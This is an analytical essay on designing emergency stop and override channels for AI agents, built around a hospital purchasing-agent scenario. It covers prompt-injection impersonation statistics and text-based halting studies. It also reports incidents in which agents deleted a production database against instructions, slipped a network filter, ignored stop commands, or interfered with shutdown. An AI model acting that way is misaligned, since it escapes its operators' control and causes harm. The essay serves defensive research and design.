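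Bigley and Roberts identified three main factors. First, commanders could quickly build up, rearrange or reset the formal structure as the emergency changed, and authority over a decision could move to the person with the most relevant expertise, even someone of lower rank. Second, the department let firefighters improvise within limits. Third, its members worked to keep a shared picture of what was happening. The hierarchy was flexible partly because everyone knew it well enough to change it without confusion.

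That explanation is plausible, but the study covered only one experienced department, so it cannot show how well the system works elsewhere. It also did not compare the department with a similar one that organised itself differently.

*The Network Governance of Crisis Response* (Moynihan, 2009) presents case studies of larger American emergencies. Moynihan found that responders still behaved partly as a network of separate organisations, even though ICS formally puts everybody under one command. They shared authority, sometimes contested it, and relied on trust as well as orders. A commander with a signed delegation may therefore still have to persuade people, particularly those who have never met the commander.

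*A Critical Evaluation of the Incident Command System and NIMS* (Buck, Trainor and Aguirre, 2006) examined the response to nine disasters, drawing on the experience of federal urban search and rescue teams. It concluded that ICS works best when its users already form a community, the work is routine for them, and few new groups or improvised arrangements emerge. Large disasters often lack all of these conditions. Neighbours start digging before the professionals arrive, and volunteers who don't know ICS may do much of the early work.

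Researchers disagree about how much central command a large emergency needs. Groenendaal and colleagues contrast a model that temporarily centralises authority over independent organisations with one that leaves more decisions to the people on the ground. They cite all three studies above for the first model, although Buck and colleagues had doubts about using it everywhere.

This research consists of case studies. Researchers can't randomly assign command systems to disasters, so a response may have failed because the disaster was worse, not because of how it was run. Still, the findings are broadly consistent. ICS helps trained people who know it and face a familiar kind of problem, and it helps less as the responders or the problem become less familiar. A first emergency takeover of an AI agent would be unfamiliar to almost everyone involved.

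### Lending authority for a few minutes

A wildfire delegation may last for weeks, but hospital trauma teams can pass leadership back and forth within a single case. *Dynamic Delegation* (Klein, Ziegert and colleagues, 2006) describes this practice at an American trauma centre, based on interviews and observation. The senior surgeon often let a less experienced doctor lead a patient's treatment. If the patient got worse or the junior doctor struggled, the senior surgeon took over again, and could hand back the lead once the danger had passed.

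Klein and colleagues argued that changing leaders helped the medical teams work reliably while also training new doctors. They explained how the practice works but did not compare patient survival rates with those of teams that kept one leader throughout.

The arrangement depends on the senior surgeon standing close enough to see the patient and take over at once, without a letter or an agreed time. The surgeon also knows the junior doctor and outranks them. An outside commander has none of these ties to the official who signs the delegation, which is a good reason for wildfire agencies to write so much down.

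### Does it prevent abuse?

These studies examined whether people could work together and adapt, and largely assumed that everyone involved was trying to help. None tested whether command systems keep out impostors or restrain dishonest commanders, so a system that did very well in these studies could still act on a forged letter.

NIMS lists "accountability" among its principles, but the word has a narrower meaning there than in a discussion of abuse. FEMA's description covers check-in and check-out, planning, clear reporting lines, personal responsibility, and tracking people and equipment. These measures mainly help responders know where everyone is, which can save lives at a fire, but they would not reveal that a commander had steered a contract to a friend.

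Some of the wildfire rules probably make abuse harder. A business advisor who watches the spending might notice that contract, and a resource advisor can report damage without going through the commander. But nobody in this research counted how often these advisors caught or missed misconduct.

The letter gives weak protection against forgery because it is only a page of text with signatures, and a stranger can't know what the administrator's signature looks like. Another Oregon form, RVFCA's *Delegation of Authority* (2021), has spaces for the fire chief's work and mobile numbers, which a doubtful reader could call to check. But a forger could enter their own numbers, so calling a number on the form is no safer than calling the one in a fake police request.

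At a wildfire, it is hard to impersonate the incoming commander because an impostor would have to fool everyone at the handover. The commander usually arrives with a team, meets the administrator, sits through hours of briefing and takes over in front of people who have been expecting them. When an emergency request arrives by email or telephone, most of those witnesses are absent.

Agencies could measure this protection by sending a team with convincing uniforms and a forged delegation to a training fire, without telling the check-in staff, and recording how far it gets. Running the exercise both with and without a list of requested teams would show how much of the protection comes from the ban on self-dispatch and how much from the credentials.

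## Which emergency commands can be open to anyone?

A stop command can be open to anyone if a false stop does little harm and the machine's owner can quickly undo it. Few machines should let just anyone direct them, because a person who directs a machine can use everything it can do. Physical stop buttons rely on this difference between stopping a machine and directing it. The difference is a less useful guide where people depend on the machine, and it offers little protection when the command is text that an AI agent reads.

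### Stopping and steering

A stranger who pauses the hospital group's purchasing agent only stops it from buying for the hospitals, but one who directs it can misuse the group's accounts and exploit its suppliers' trust.

This justifies asking for less proof before a pause, but asking for none at all is a bigger step. Suppose there are *n* genuine emergencies a year, and an open stop prevents harm *S* in each because someone can act without waiting for permission. If false stops happen *m* times a year and cost *C* each, opening the stop to everyone is worthwhile when

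*nS* > *mC*.

If the purchasing agent has one emergency a year and an open pause would save $50,000, the group could tolerate almost 100 false pauses that cost $500 each. But a false pause that lasts past 04:00 might cost $20,000, and three of those would cost more than the open pause saves.

The number of false stops depends largely on where the button is. A prankster has to stand beside an escalator to stop it, perhaps in view of a camera, and can stop only that one. Anyone on the internet could press a pause button on a public web page, and a simple program could press it every minute.

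### The escalator at Davis station

The machinery standard ISO 13850, which Perez quotes, requires an emergency stop that overrides the machine's other functions and is "initiated by a single human action", so the stop cannot also require a password.

Shortly before five in the morning on 27 February 2026, Steven McCluskey fell at the bottom of an escalator at Davis station in Somerville, Massachusetts. The steps caught his clothing, and his shirt tightened around his throat. Anyone could have pressed the marked stop button beside the escalator, but nobody did for more than twenty minutes. About 12 people walked past before somebody called 911 roughly 18 minutes after the fall, according to Elevator World's *Fatal MBTA Escalator Accident Back in the News Amid Probe*. A transit employee stopped the escalator at 5:21, and McCluskey died ten days later.

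Indifference does not fully explain this. Two riders pulled at McCluskey briefly before moving on, and another person called for help, so some people were willing to act but did not think of the button or did not know about it. The Boston transit authority later ran a campaign reminding riders that they could use it. When the same escalator trapped a woman in July, someone stopped it within about two minutes. The City of Cambridge's *Escalator Safety* (2026) reports that passers-by also stopped an escalator in June after it caught someone's loose clothing, and the person was unhurt. Two rescues are too few to show that the campaign worked, and news coverage of McCluskey's death may also have made people more aware of the button.

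Washington's transit authority once chose not to publicise its escalator stop buttons because it feared that pranksters would press them and make riders fall. The fear was reasonable, since an emergency stop is abrupt enough to injure people. The authority put up prominent signs only after a rider was strangled by clothing caught in an escalator. London fines anyone who activates an emergency system without reasonable cause, but Perez points out that when everyone can press a button, it may be impossible to find out who did.

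The hospital group could make the same mistake as Washington by installing a pause button for the purchasing agent but telling only the purchasing managers about it. The night staff wouldn't know they could use it.

### Asking someone else to stop

Some systems let anyone raise the alarm but leave the decision to a trained person. On modern British trains, the passenger alarm applies the brakes if the train is standing at a platform. Between stations, it alerts the driver, who can stop or carry on to the next platform, where passengers can get out safely.

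This arrangement can fail if the people who raised the alarm don't know that anyone has noticed. At Holland Park station on the London Underground in 2013, passengers in a smoke-filled carriage pulled the alarm and saw little or no response. About thirteen of them, including children, climbed out of the ends of the carriages onto the track. In a similar incident at Clapham Common in 2023, around 100 passengers got themselves out of a train that was partly in a tunnel.

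Sending the alarm to a driver does not prevent misuse either. One British train company counted 219 malicious activations in 2018, which caused more than 4,100 minutes of delay, or about 19 minutes each.

California divides the power in a similar way at oil refineries, where an abrupt shutdown can release dangerous material. Any employee may recommend a shutdown because of a safety hazard, but the qualified operator in charge of the unit has the authority to order one. In the hospital case, a supplier's night desk could recommend a pause and the duty pharmacist could order it. The supplier wouldn't need access to the agent, and a false recommendation would take up a few minutes of the pharmacist's time.

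### Driverless cars in California

California has gone further than most places in letting outside responders give orders to an automated system. A 2024 law, AB 1777, and new regulations from the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) set the rules for driverless-car companies. The emergency provisions took effect on 1 July 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Autonomous vehicle regulations establishing oversight and enforcement requirements*.

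| What a responder does | What the company must provide |
|---|---|
| Closes an area to driverless cars | An instruction to its fleet, within two minutes, to leave or avoid the area |
| Calls the emergency line | An answer within 30 seconds from someone who knows the car's situation |
| Speaks to staff through the car | A two-way voice link, also within 30 seconds |
| Tells remote staff to stop or move a car | Staff who can immobilise the car and follow responders' instructions |
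| Takes over a car at the scene | Access to any manual override system, with instructions |

An order closing an area to driverless cars is called a geofencing directive. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) describes it as a temporary "do not enter" zone, and a company whose cars ignore it may have its permit restricted or suspended. The directive does more than a stop command because it makes cars leave the area, but the company still chooses where they go. Someone who forged a directive could clear a district of driverless taxis, which might strand passengers, but could not send the taxis to a particular address.

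Forging a directive may not be hard. In the text of the law published by FindLaw, "emergency response official" includes dispatchers, police officers and first responders but is "not limited to" them, and a directive may arrive by any "commonly available" means of communication. Neither definition specifies how a company should check the sender. Criminals already pose as police to obtain customer data, and the two-minute deadline leaves little time to call back. A company must tell officials how to send it these directives, so it could at least ask them to use a channel it can verify.

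The rules for driving a car remotely are much stricter. According to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026), remote drivers must have held a licence for at least three years and have no negligent-operator points on it. A responder who wants a car moved can therefore give instructions to a trained driver at the company, or use an override at the car, if it has one.

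The strongest case for these rules comes from a power cut in San Francisco on 20 December 2025. The traffic signals went out, and cars belonging to Waymo, the largest driverless taxi company in the state, stopped for at least two minutes 1,593 times. The city's dispatchers called the company 31 times to ask it to move the cars, and one call was on hold for 53 minutes. Eventually the mayor contacted Waymo's chief executive personally. The power cut came before the new rules, so it can't show whether they work. A company could answer every call within 30 seconds and still take hours to clear the streets.

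Driverless cars have also had an unofficial stop that anyone could use. In 2023 activists immobilised them by placing traffic cones on their bonnets. A cone is easy to remove, but until someone removes it, a car stopped in a traffic lane can block a fire engine. Companies must now report whether an immobilised car blocked an emergency vehicle or stopped on railway tracks.

### Strangers and pacemakers

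A patient with a pacemaker may collapse far from home and need help from a clinician who isn't registered with the device. Requiring a password might keep the clinician from adjusting the pacemaker in time, but if no password is required, an attacker with a radio could adjust it too.

Some researchers have proposed treating closeness to the patient as proof of the right to access an implant. Mosenia (2017), in *Addressing Security and Privacy Challenges in Internet of Things*, describes an implant with a light sensor that responds to a smartphone's flashlight. The clinician holds the phone against the patient's body, and the light wakes the implant and transmits a key that the two devices use to encrypt their radio link. Using light to wake the implant also makes it harder for a distant attacker to drain the battery by waking it repeatedly. The laboratory tests used bacon and beef in place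 of a patient's body.

The reasoning is that anyone who can hold a phone against a patient's chest could already harm the patient in simpler ways. That makes it acceptable to give a stranger much more than a stop command. A stop command alone isn't enough, because switching off a pacemaker may be the worst thing to do. But being close to the patient doesn't show that someone is trained or means well. An abusive partner could use the light while the patient slept.

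A related idea is to require touch. The clinician's device measures the patient's heartbeat at the skin, and the implant grants access if the reading matches its own. This works only if nobody can take the reading from a distance. Mosenia also describes attacks that pick up signals leaking from the body and from medical devices, including sounds captured with a laser microphone, so an attacker may be able to measure the heartbeat without touching the patient.

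For an AI agent, the nearest equivalent is a physical pause button in a room that strangers can't easily enter. The hospital group could put one in each of its six pharmacies. At 02:30 the regional emergency team could call any pharmacy on its published number and ask the pharmacist to press the button. A team member's phone could also report its location over the internet, but an attacker's phone could fake the same location.

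### When stopping does harm

Stopping a car in traffic, a refinery or a pacemaker can itself be dangerous. The purchasing agent is safe to pause for a while, but an attacker who paused it at 03:55 every night would leave the hospitals short of supplies within days, even without the power to place orders.

Faking an emergency can also give an attacker access, in addition to stopping the system. Mosenia demonstrated attacks on home and industrial systems in which forged sensor messages trigger an emergency response. The thesis lists overridden access controls as a possible consequence. For example, if a building's fire alarm unlocks its doors, a burglar can get in by setting off the alarm. An AI agent would have the same weakness if declaring an emergency both paused it and opened its logs to the person who declared it.

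Another consequence on the list is "unintended ignorance". People who have dealt with many false alarms may ignore the next one or switch the system off. Something similar happened at a DuPont chemical plant in La Porte, Texas, in 2014. Genuine alarms in the control room showed high pressure, but the operators blamed a common, harmless problem they had seen many times. The pressure came from a toxic chemical, and its release killed four workers.

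An attacker who wanted control of the purchasing agent could create that familiarity deliberately by triggering false pauses every night for two weeks, then start the real attack once tired staff had disabled the pause button. The cost *C* of a false stop should therefore include the chance that people stop trusting the safeguard, which makes an open stop less attractive than it would be if *C* covered only a few late orders.

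Attackers may also want to disable a stop directly. Triton, malicious software found in a Saudi petrochemical plant in 2017, was designed to reprogram the controllers that shut the plant down safely. Investigators discovered it only because it accidentally triggered a shutdown.

### Who may override a city's software?

Mushkani (2025), in *Right-to-Override for Critical Urban Control Systems*, proposes that any resident may request an override of the automated systems that control traffic signals, public buildings and electricity supply, but only three bodies can order one. This is a compromise between letting anyone stop a system and letting only its operator do so.

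| Who decides | Grounds | Longest override |
|---|---|---|
| The operator's duty engineer | An immediate risk to safety or to the system | 4 hours |
| A municipal controller | A measure of fairness, accessibility or service has crossed an agreed limit | 72 hours |
| A civic board that includes community representatives | Serious, persistent or systemic effects | 30 days |

The engineer may act on incomplete evidence, but the slower bodies must cite a measurement that has crossed its limit. An override can only switch the system to a fallback that engineers have tested in advance, such as fixed-time traffic signals with a walking phase in every cycle. Outsiders therefore have some influence over what the system does but can't give it new instructions.

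A fallback would suit the purchasing agent well. In an override, the ordering system could send the routine 04:00 orders from an approved list without the agent. The hospitals would get their basic supplies, and an impostor who triggered the override could only make the group place its usual orders.

Mushkani tested the idea in simulations. The override cut the median pedestrian's wait from 90 seconds to 56 and raised the average vehicle delay by six seconds. In a simulated electricity shortage, the original software cut 5.6 times as large a share of the supply to customers with medical or accessibility needs as to other customers. The override lowered that ratio to 0.7 with the same total cut. But the data were artificial, and the fallback rules were written to protect the groups whose results improved. The simulations show that the fallbacks can work, but they don't show whether residents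 and officials would use the power well. Mushkani acknowledges that real deployments would need protection against strategic overrides.

The proposal also does little for an outsider who needs to act quickly. A resident can only make a request, and the only decision-maker who can act before the evidence is complete works for the operator. If nobody at the hospital group answered at 02:30, the regional team would have to reach a municipal controller.

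### "This is an emergency"

An outsider with no access to the control plane may try to stop an agent by writing to it. The message will probably claim that there is an emergency, or that the sender has authority. Neither claim is useful evidence, as Bayes' rule shows:

odds that the sender is genuine, given the claim = odds before the claim × *P*(claim | genuine) / *P*(claim | impostor).

A genuine responder would almost certainly mention the emergency, but so would any competent impostor, so mentioning it hardly changes the odds that the sender is genuine. An answer from the regional team's published phone number would be better evidence, because an impostor would have trouble producing it.

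Agents nevertheless sometimes accept such claims. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) reports on a public competition in which people tried to plant instructions in material that agents read. Of the 111,270 attempts that impersonated an authority or the user, 3.4% succeeded. An attacker can try repeatedly, and if each attempt had an independent 3.4% chance, twenty attempts would give roughly even odds of at least one success.

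Under Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, the model should be suspicious of unverified claims that a message comes from Anthropic, and should scrutinize requests to unlock behaviour more than requests to be more careful. The second rule reflects the difference in risk between stopping an agent and steering it, since a model that is too careful at a stranger's request usually does less damage than one that is too obliging. OpenAI's Model Spec gives no authority by default to instructions inside tool outputs or quoted text.

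But a request for caution can be harmful too. An email asking the purchasing agent to hold all dialysis orders until someone has checked them for contamination would sound responsible, but it could leave patients without treatment. A request to stop can also turn into a request for control, as when the Discord impostor obtained both a shutdown and administrative access. Shapira and colleagues suggest writing the owner's permanent user ID into the agent's instructions so that the agent can check it in every channel. That would help the agent recognise its owner, but not an outside responder whose ID nobody had added.

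### Stopping an agent with text

*Can We Stop Malicious AI?* measured how well text can stop an agent. Its benchmark, KILLBENCH, gave web-browsing agents 550 harmful prompts, such as requests to collect people's personal details. The researchers placed a halting message on the second page each agent visited and recorded whether the agent stopped at once. They also showed the messages to agents doing 250 legitimate tasks. The table gives the results for GPT-5.2, the only model tested on both sets of tasks.

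| Type of message | Harmful tasks halted at once | Legitimate tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 78.7% |
| Direct order to stop | 52.9% | 0.8% |
| Message refined by trial and error | 50.0% | 22.0% |
| Legal warning | 31.9% | 1.6% |
| Text optimised against a different model | 6.1% | 48.4% |

The messages that stopped harmful agents also stopped most legitimate ones. A direct order halted about half the harmful tasks and ruined nearly all the legitimate work. Anyone who can put text on a page that such an agent reads may therefore already be able to stop it, whether or not its operator intended that. For example, a rival supplier could use its own website to halt the purchasing agent.

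Results varied widely between models and set-ups. The refined message stopped 98% of the image-reading agents built on Grok-4.3 that had not already refused the task. Averaged over all four types of message, the rate was 46% for GPT-5.2 and 9% for Gemma 4. Someone who wants an agent to do harm can also instruct it to ignore halting messages. On Grok-4.3, such instructions reduced the refined message's success from 71% of all harmful tasks to 31%.

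These rates probably overstate how well the method would work in practice, because the researchers made sure that every agent still running saw the message, while a real agent might never visit the page. The researchers also ran each test only once, covered only web agents, and measured whether the agent stopped, not whether stopping it prevented harm.

The paper suggests placing messages only on pages where misuse would matter most, such as payment and account-settings pages, to limit the damage to legitimate agents. That may be worthwhile for a website, which has no other way to reach unknown agents. It is a poor plan for the regional team, which can arrange an out-of-band route to the purchasing agent in advance.

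## Which lessons from hospitals and incident command hold for AI agents?

Lessons about preparing for an emergency mostly hold for AI agents, but those that rely on punishment or slow review mostly don't. An operator can set up emergency access in advance, limit it and record its use, as hospitals do. But a hospital override usually lets a known employee read records, and a fire commander gives orders to people who can object. A responder who overrides an AI agent may be a stranger, and the agent may take thousands of actions before anyone reviews the first.

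| Lesson | Verdict | Reason, or change needed |
|---|---|---|
| Prepare the way in before the emergency | Holds | An agent leaves even less time to improvise |
| Keep some things beyond the reach of any override | Holds | Software can enforce this without judging the emergency |
| Write down what the responder may do | Holds with changes | Software needs a list of commands, not general duties |
| Admit only responders whom somebody requested | Holds with changes | The operator must define a request in advance, in case nobody answers |
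| Brief the newcomer before handing over | Holds with changes | The briefing must already exist, and a pause can't wait for it |
| Account for everyone at the scene | Holds with changes | The list must include copies and sub-agents |
| Act first and review later | Holds with changes | Only for actions that someone can undo |
| Deter misuse with punishment | Fails for outsiders | The penalty rarely reaches them |
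| Rely on subordinates to question a bad order | Fails | Software may simply carry it out |
| Give each supervisor about five subordinates | Fails | There may be thousands of agents |

### From records to infusion pumps

Some hospital overrides let a doctor read private information, such as a genetic report, while others already control actions. For example, a doctor who overrides the restriction on an infusion pump, which feeds a drug into a patient at a set rate, can kill the patient with a wrong setting. But the patient may also die if the restriction stops a doctor who needs to change the rate.

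*Controlled BTG* (Tasali, Sublett and Vasserman, 2020) describes a design for break-glass access for networks of medical devices. Each override covers one patient and lets the clinician who declares the emergency use all of that patient's devices and records.

During an emergency, the system refuses every request for a restricted item, including requests it would normally allow, and grants all other requests. The access rules are restricted too, so even a system administrator can't change them until the emergency is over. One of the largest American healthcare groups has a similar limit in its record system. Its primary care doctors can break the glass for most patients, but not for those of a federally funded substance abuse clinic.

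This lesson holds almost unchanged for AI agents. A responder who could edit the purchasing agent's access rules could create a permanent account and come back months later. The hospital group could put those rules, the log and the suppliers' bank details in *R*. The one-patient limit needs more thought, because a single purchasing agent serves six hospitals and overriding it could affect every patient in the group.

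Two other features of the design suit a bedside better than an agent. The first is that Tasali and colleagues allow an override even when the system can't keep a detailed log, which the pharmacist's rule forbids. The system then enters an "uncontrolled" state, which it can leave only after an audit. That is reasonable for a pump that is running too fast, but risky for the stronger powers over an agent. The paper gives a shortage of network bandwidth as one reason logging might fail, and an attacker can cause such a shortage deliberately.

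Second, the override lasts until a clinician ends it, because an automatic cut-off could interrupt treatment. A clinician has good reason to end it when the patient recovers, but a thief would keep it open. It is safer to give an outside responder a short permission that they can renew.

Tasali and colleagues also want the system to return to a known safe state after the emergency. Software can restore its own permissions, but it can't remove a drug from a patient. "Act first and review later" therefore works less well for a pump than for a record, even without an AI agent.

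Some implants avoid the problem by giving the responder very little control. *Balancing Security and Safety*, by James, Schmitt and colleagues, describes devices that enter a prepared emergency mode, such as pacing the heart at a fixed rate, when someone holds a magnet near them. The fallback list of routine orders would serve as the purchasing agent's emergency mode.

James and colleagues argue that no emergency mechanism can maximise safety, security and accountability at once. They base this on general principles and research in neighbouring fields, and did not test it. Their practical recommendations are still useful for agents. They want regulators to set a maximum delay for emergency access, and they want failed overrides logged as well as successful ones, because a run of failed attempts may be the first sign that someone is trying stolen credentials.

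### Strangers with temporary credentials

The email trial at the American medical centre worked on employees, who had jobs to lose. Punishment can also restrain members of the regional team, because they have an employer too. But it can't be the main defence against someone impersonating them, who may be abroad and out of reach.

The pump design handles strangers better. It includes a "visitor", such as a doctor from another hospital with temporary credentials. The visitor normally can't operate the pump but can change the infusion rate in a declared emergency. Even if nobody on the ward knows the doctor, the hospital has already issued the credentials. Wildfire agencies do much the same through mutual-aid agreements and lists of requested crews.

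An operator can treat an outsider almost like staff if it enrols them beforehand. Enrolment wouldn't have helped Hugging Face in July, because it didn't know whose agents were attacking it and had no operator to enrol with.

Even an enrolled responder should probably get less power than the visiting doctor. The rules that Tasali and colleagues checked let anyone with an account declare an emergency, so a thief with a visitor's credentials could reach the pump controls. A nurse might notice a stranger doing this on a ward, but nobody would be there to notice a thief using the regional team's credentials from another country.

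The ban on self-dispatch also needs adjusting, since it would have kept the regional team out at 02:30. The hospital group could agree in advance that unanswered calls to two named managers count as a request. An attacker could make both managers miss the calls by flooding their phones, so unanswered calls should authorize only a pause.

### How much can an agent do before a review?

If an agent takes *r* actions a second and a review begins after *t* seconds, the number of actions before the review is

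*N* = *r* × *t*.

A hospital employee who opened a new record every two minutes would open 30 in the hour before a review began. An AI agent taking one action a second would take 3,600 in that hour. At ten a second it would take 36,000, and a hundred copies working at that rate would take 3.6 million.

The same formula gives the review interval that an agent would need. A clerk who took one action a minute, day and night, would take 1,440 actions between daily reviews. An agent that takes one action a second reaches that number in 24 minutes. A hospital that reviews its clerks daily would therefore have to review the agent every 24 minutes to keep the same limit on unreviewed actions, and few hospitals could find enough staff to do that.

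An agent's speed also changes which power a responder needs. Suppose the six hospitals had 300 orders due that morning and the purchasing agent began cancelling them at 01:40, one every two seconds. It would finish at 01:50, forty minutes before the regional team heard about it. Pausing the agent at 02:30 would save none of those orders. The team would need someone to reinstate them, and an attacker could do much more harm with the power to reinstate orders than with the power to pause the agent.

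The hospitals would still have a chance, because a person can reverse a cancellation in the database until the suppliers start loading their lorries at 05:00. An agent that transfers money or opens a valve may leave no time to undo the action. "Act first and review later" depends on having that time, whether the agent or the person who has taken control of it is acting.

### Operators who could not stop their own agents

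Counting actions can understate the danger, because a single action may cause serious damage. In April 2026 an AI coding agent used one command to delete the live database of PocketOS, a platform for rental businesses, along with the backups on the same storage volume. According to SecureWorld's *When the Machine Guesses*, the agent ran into a problem and found a digital key in an unrelated file. The key allowed any action at PocketOS's hosting company, including deletion. The agent used it on an older interface that lacked the safety check in newer tools.

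An AI coding agent deleted PocketOS's production database and backups in nine seconds. Its instructions prohibited destructive commands unless someone asked for them. OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) records a 30-hour outage. No responder, inside or outside the company, could have stepped in quickly enough. A key with narrower permissions might have prevented the deletion, and backups stored elsewhere would have made recovery easier.

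OpenAI had more time in September, but its automatic stop still failed. According to *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online* (Stan, 2026), an agent in a closed training environment found a gap in the network filter on 20 September and used it to send questions to an outside chatbot. An alert went off about 12 minutes after the first successful question, and a staff member acknowledged it three minutes later. The training run should then have stopped automatically, but staff had to end it by hand about two and a half hours after the alert. An agent acting once a second would take about 9,000 actions in that time.

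Nobody at OpenAI had to prove their identity or ask for authority, and the company knew of the problem within 15 minutes. Even perfect credentials would not have helped an outside responder if they led to the same faulty stop command. Hospitals can assume that an override will open the patient's record, but an operator of AI agents has to test that its stop command stops the agent.

In the third case, in February 2026, Summer Yue, an alignment director at Meta, connected an OpenClaw agent to her email and told it to confirm before acting. According to Yue's account in the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026), the agent lost this instruction during context compaction, in which the program shortens a long conversation to fit the model's input. It then tried to delete emails despite repeated commands to stop. Yue couldn't stop it from her phone and had to run to the computer hosting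 it, "like I was defusing a bomb", as Fortune (2026) quotes her.

Yue's typed commands were in-band, and ending the program on its host was out-of-band. Some models have also interfered with shutdown in tests, as Futurism reported of OpenAI's older o1 model, so an override must not depend on the agent's cooperation. The inbox case suggests that an in-band stop may fail even when the agent doesn't resist shutdown, because the agent has lost one sentence of its instructions.

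### The limits of stops and rollbacks

Gardhouse and colleagues doubt that traditional emergency controls will work well on agents. A kill switch triggered by specific events works only if someone predicts those events, which is hard when an agent meets new situations. A rollback needs a safe state to return to, and there may not be one after an agent has taken irreversible actions. They add that agents can work faster than people can follow, especially when several agents and sub-agents interact.

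The first objection applies to automatic switches, but a pharmacist who sees the dialysis orders disappear can ask for a pause without having predicted that they would. Automatic switches are faster than people, though. Refineries and chemical plants use automatic systems that halt a process when they detect a hazardous condition, and Feldgoise and colleagues cite these as a precedent for AI kill switches. An operator could use automatic stops for the dangers it can predict and rely on people for the rest.

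Neither kind of stop deals with dangers that are both fast and unforeseen, such as the deletion at PocketOS. The remaining protection is to limit what the agent can do beforehand, through the operator's ordinary permissions rather than an emergency override.

The objection about rollbacks is harder to answer. Povey allowed optimistic access only if there was a tested way to undo each action, and many of an agent's actions wouldn't meet that condition. An email can't be unsent, and a supplier may have sold the hospital's dialysis fluid to somebody else. At best, a responder can stop the agent from taking more actions like these.

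Gardhouse and colleagues criticise the EU AI Act for assuming that people can halt an agent and reverse what it has done. They also point out that the Act doesn't clearly require operators to adopt complex oversight measures. The EU has postponed the Act's rules for high-risk systems until December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the system.

### Orders that nobody questions

A fire crew given a dangerous order can ask whether the commander knows about a hazard such as an old mine on the slope. Moynihan found in case studies that responders sometimes contested authority even under a formal single command. Such challenges hinder bad commanders, although they also slow down good ones.

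The software that carries out an agent's actions has no such instinct. If someone with valid credentials changes an order from 50 boxes to 50,000, the ordering system will send it unless a programmer has set a limit. The model may object, since some developers train their models to question unusual requests. But the agents in Shapira and colleagues' tests refused some impostors and obeyed others, so an operator can't rely on the model to object. A genuine responder also wouldn't want the agent to question an order to stop.

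A second person or a fixed rule therefore has to check the order before it reaches the agent. But software follows a rule even when the people who wrote it meant something else. Tasali and colleagues ran their rules through a model checker, a program that searches for situations in which a set of rules breaks a stated requirement. In one version, the system would have refused a nurse's request to change the infusion rate during an emergency. The rule about the pump allowed the request, but an unrelated rule returned "deny", and the system gave priority to refusals.

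The researchers corrected the fault by giving permissions priority. Specialists had written the sample, which had only a handful of rules, so a hospital with hundreds of rules should expect more faults. Checking the rules was easier than dealing with the mistake during an emergency, and operators of agents could use the same method. But Tasali and colleagues left building the system and testing its performance for later, and a check of the rules can't show how clinicians would use them under pressure.

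The wildfire letter can still work for AI agents if someone translates it into terms an access system can enforce. Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, warns that lawmakers who want kill switches have left unclear who may use one, what it shuts off and when its use is justified. The letter, a one-page delegation of authority, settles at least the first two points. A human commander can interpret "full authority" over the people and equipment at a fire, but an access system needs the names of the agent, the accounts and the permitted commands. Without them, it will refuse everything or allow too much.

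Briefings need similar treatment. An incoming fire team spends hours learning what an outsider couldn't guess, and an agent taking one action a second could take more than 10,000 actions in that time. The regional team should be able to pause the purchasing agent before learning much about it. The one thing the team needs to know immediately is that the routine orders go out at 04:00, which the hospital group could write down well in advance.

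### One command, many copies

A fire commander can usually find the crews because every responder has to check in, but an operator of AI agents may not know where they all are. Redwood Research found that the OpenAI experiments behind the Hugging Face attack had launched tens of thousands of agents on several models. Ordinary operators run far fewer, but even one agent can create sub-agents, and a large model may run in many data centres at once. Stan cites a Bloomberg report that companies build these systems to avoid single points of failure and may not control all the data centres. This redundancy may also keep a system running when somebody tries to stop it.

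FEMA's guideline of one supervisor for every five people doesn't work at this scale. Supervising the 1,200 agents that found a way to communicate would have taken 240 supervisors, plus more people to supervise them. Any workable stop has to reach all the copies with one command, which makes that command more valuable to attackers.

It also has to reach them reliably. If a stop command works on any one copy with probability *q*, and the failures are independent, the chance that it stops all *n* copies is

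*qⁿ*.

If the command has a 99% chance of stopping each copy, it stops all of 20 copies about 82% of the time, and all of 100 copies only about 37% of the time. One surviving copy of the purchasing agent might do little damage, or it might cancel every order that a responder had just reinstated. Failures may also have a shared cause. For example, if all the copies depend on one faulty shutdown mechanism, the command could fail on every copy at once.

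The fire service's practice of checking people in is worth keeping for AI agents. The operator's software should record each copy or sub-agent when it starts, in a register the agents can't edit. After a stop, someone should compare the register with what is still running, much as a fire crew counts its members after leaving a building. A copy that never checked in would be missing from the register, so the responder would also need to look for activity that no registered agent explains, such as a new cancellation arriving at a supplier after the pause.

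## How could an override channel for AI agents be built?

The hospital group could build an override channel for its purchasing agent from existing parts, such as security keys, expiring permissions, and a software gate that every order must pass through. Researchers have tested several of these parts, but mostly against faults and attacks they scripted themselves. There is much less evidence on whether people woken at 02:40 would approve the right requests.

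In this design, the company that hosts the agent runs a 24-hour emergency desk. The regional emergency team can ask the desk to run any of a short list of prepared commands, but the team has no password to the group's systems.

### Before the emergency

The group and the team sign an agreement, as fire services do for mutual aid. It lists which roles on the team may make requests, which commands they may request, and the phone number of the team's control room. Each duty officer registers a security key, a small device that signs messages with a secret that never leaves the device. Unanswered calls to the purchasing manager and the deputy count as a request for a pause.

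The group also chooses five key holders who can approve the team's requests: its director on call, its IT security officer, the duty pharmacist at its largest hospital, the hosting company's night manager, and the duty manager of a neighbouring hospital group. They approve requests on their own devices, never through the agent. *Agent Authenticator* (2026), a design for agents' own keys, also sends approval requests to the person's device, so the procedure is the same wherever the agent runs.

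Everyone involved needs written instructions. AWS's *AGENTOPS07-BP04 Implement break-glass operational runbooks* recommends that these include backup contacts, the conditions for acting and the criteria for returning to normal. It also recommends keeping offline copies, since a guide stored on the failed system would be unavailable. AWS gives no results from trying out these recommendations.

One of AWS's example triggers is an error rate above 50% for 15 minutes. That would have missed the hospital emergency, because the ordering system accepted every cancellation without an error. An automatic pause after ten cancellations in five minutes would have stopped the agent after about 20 seconds, because it was making one cancellation every two seconds. The group needs outside responders for emergencies that nobody wrote a limit for.

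### From the call to the pause

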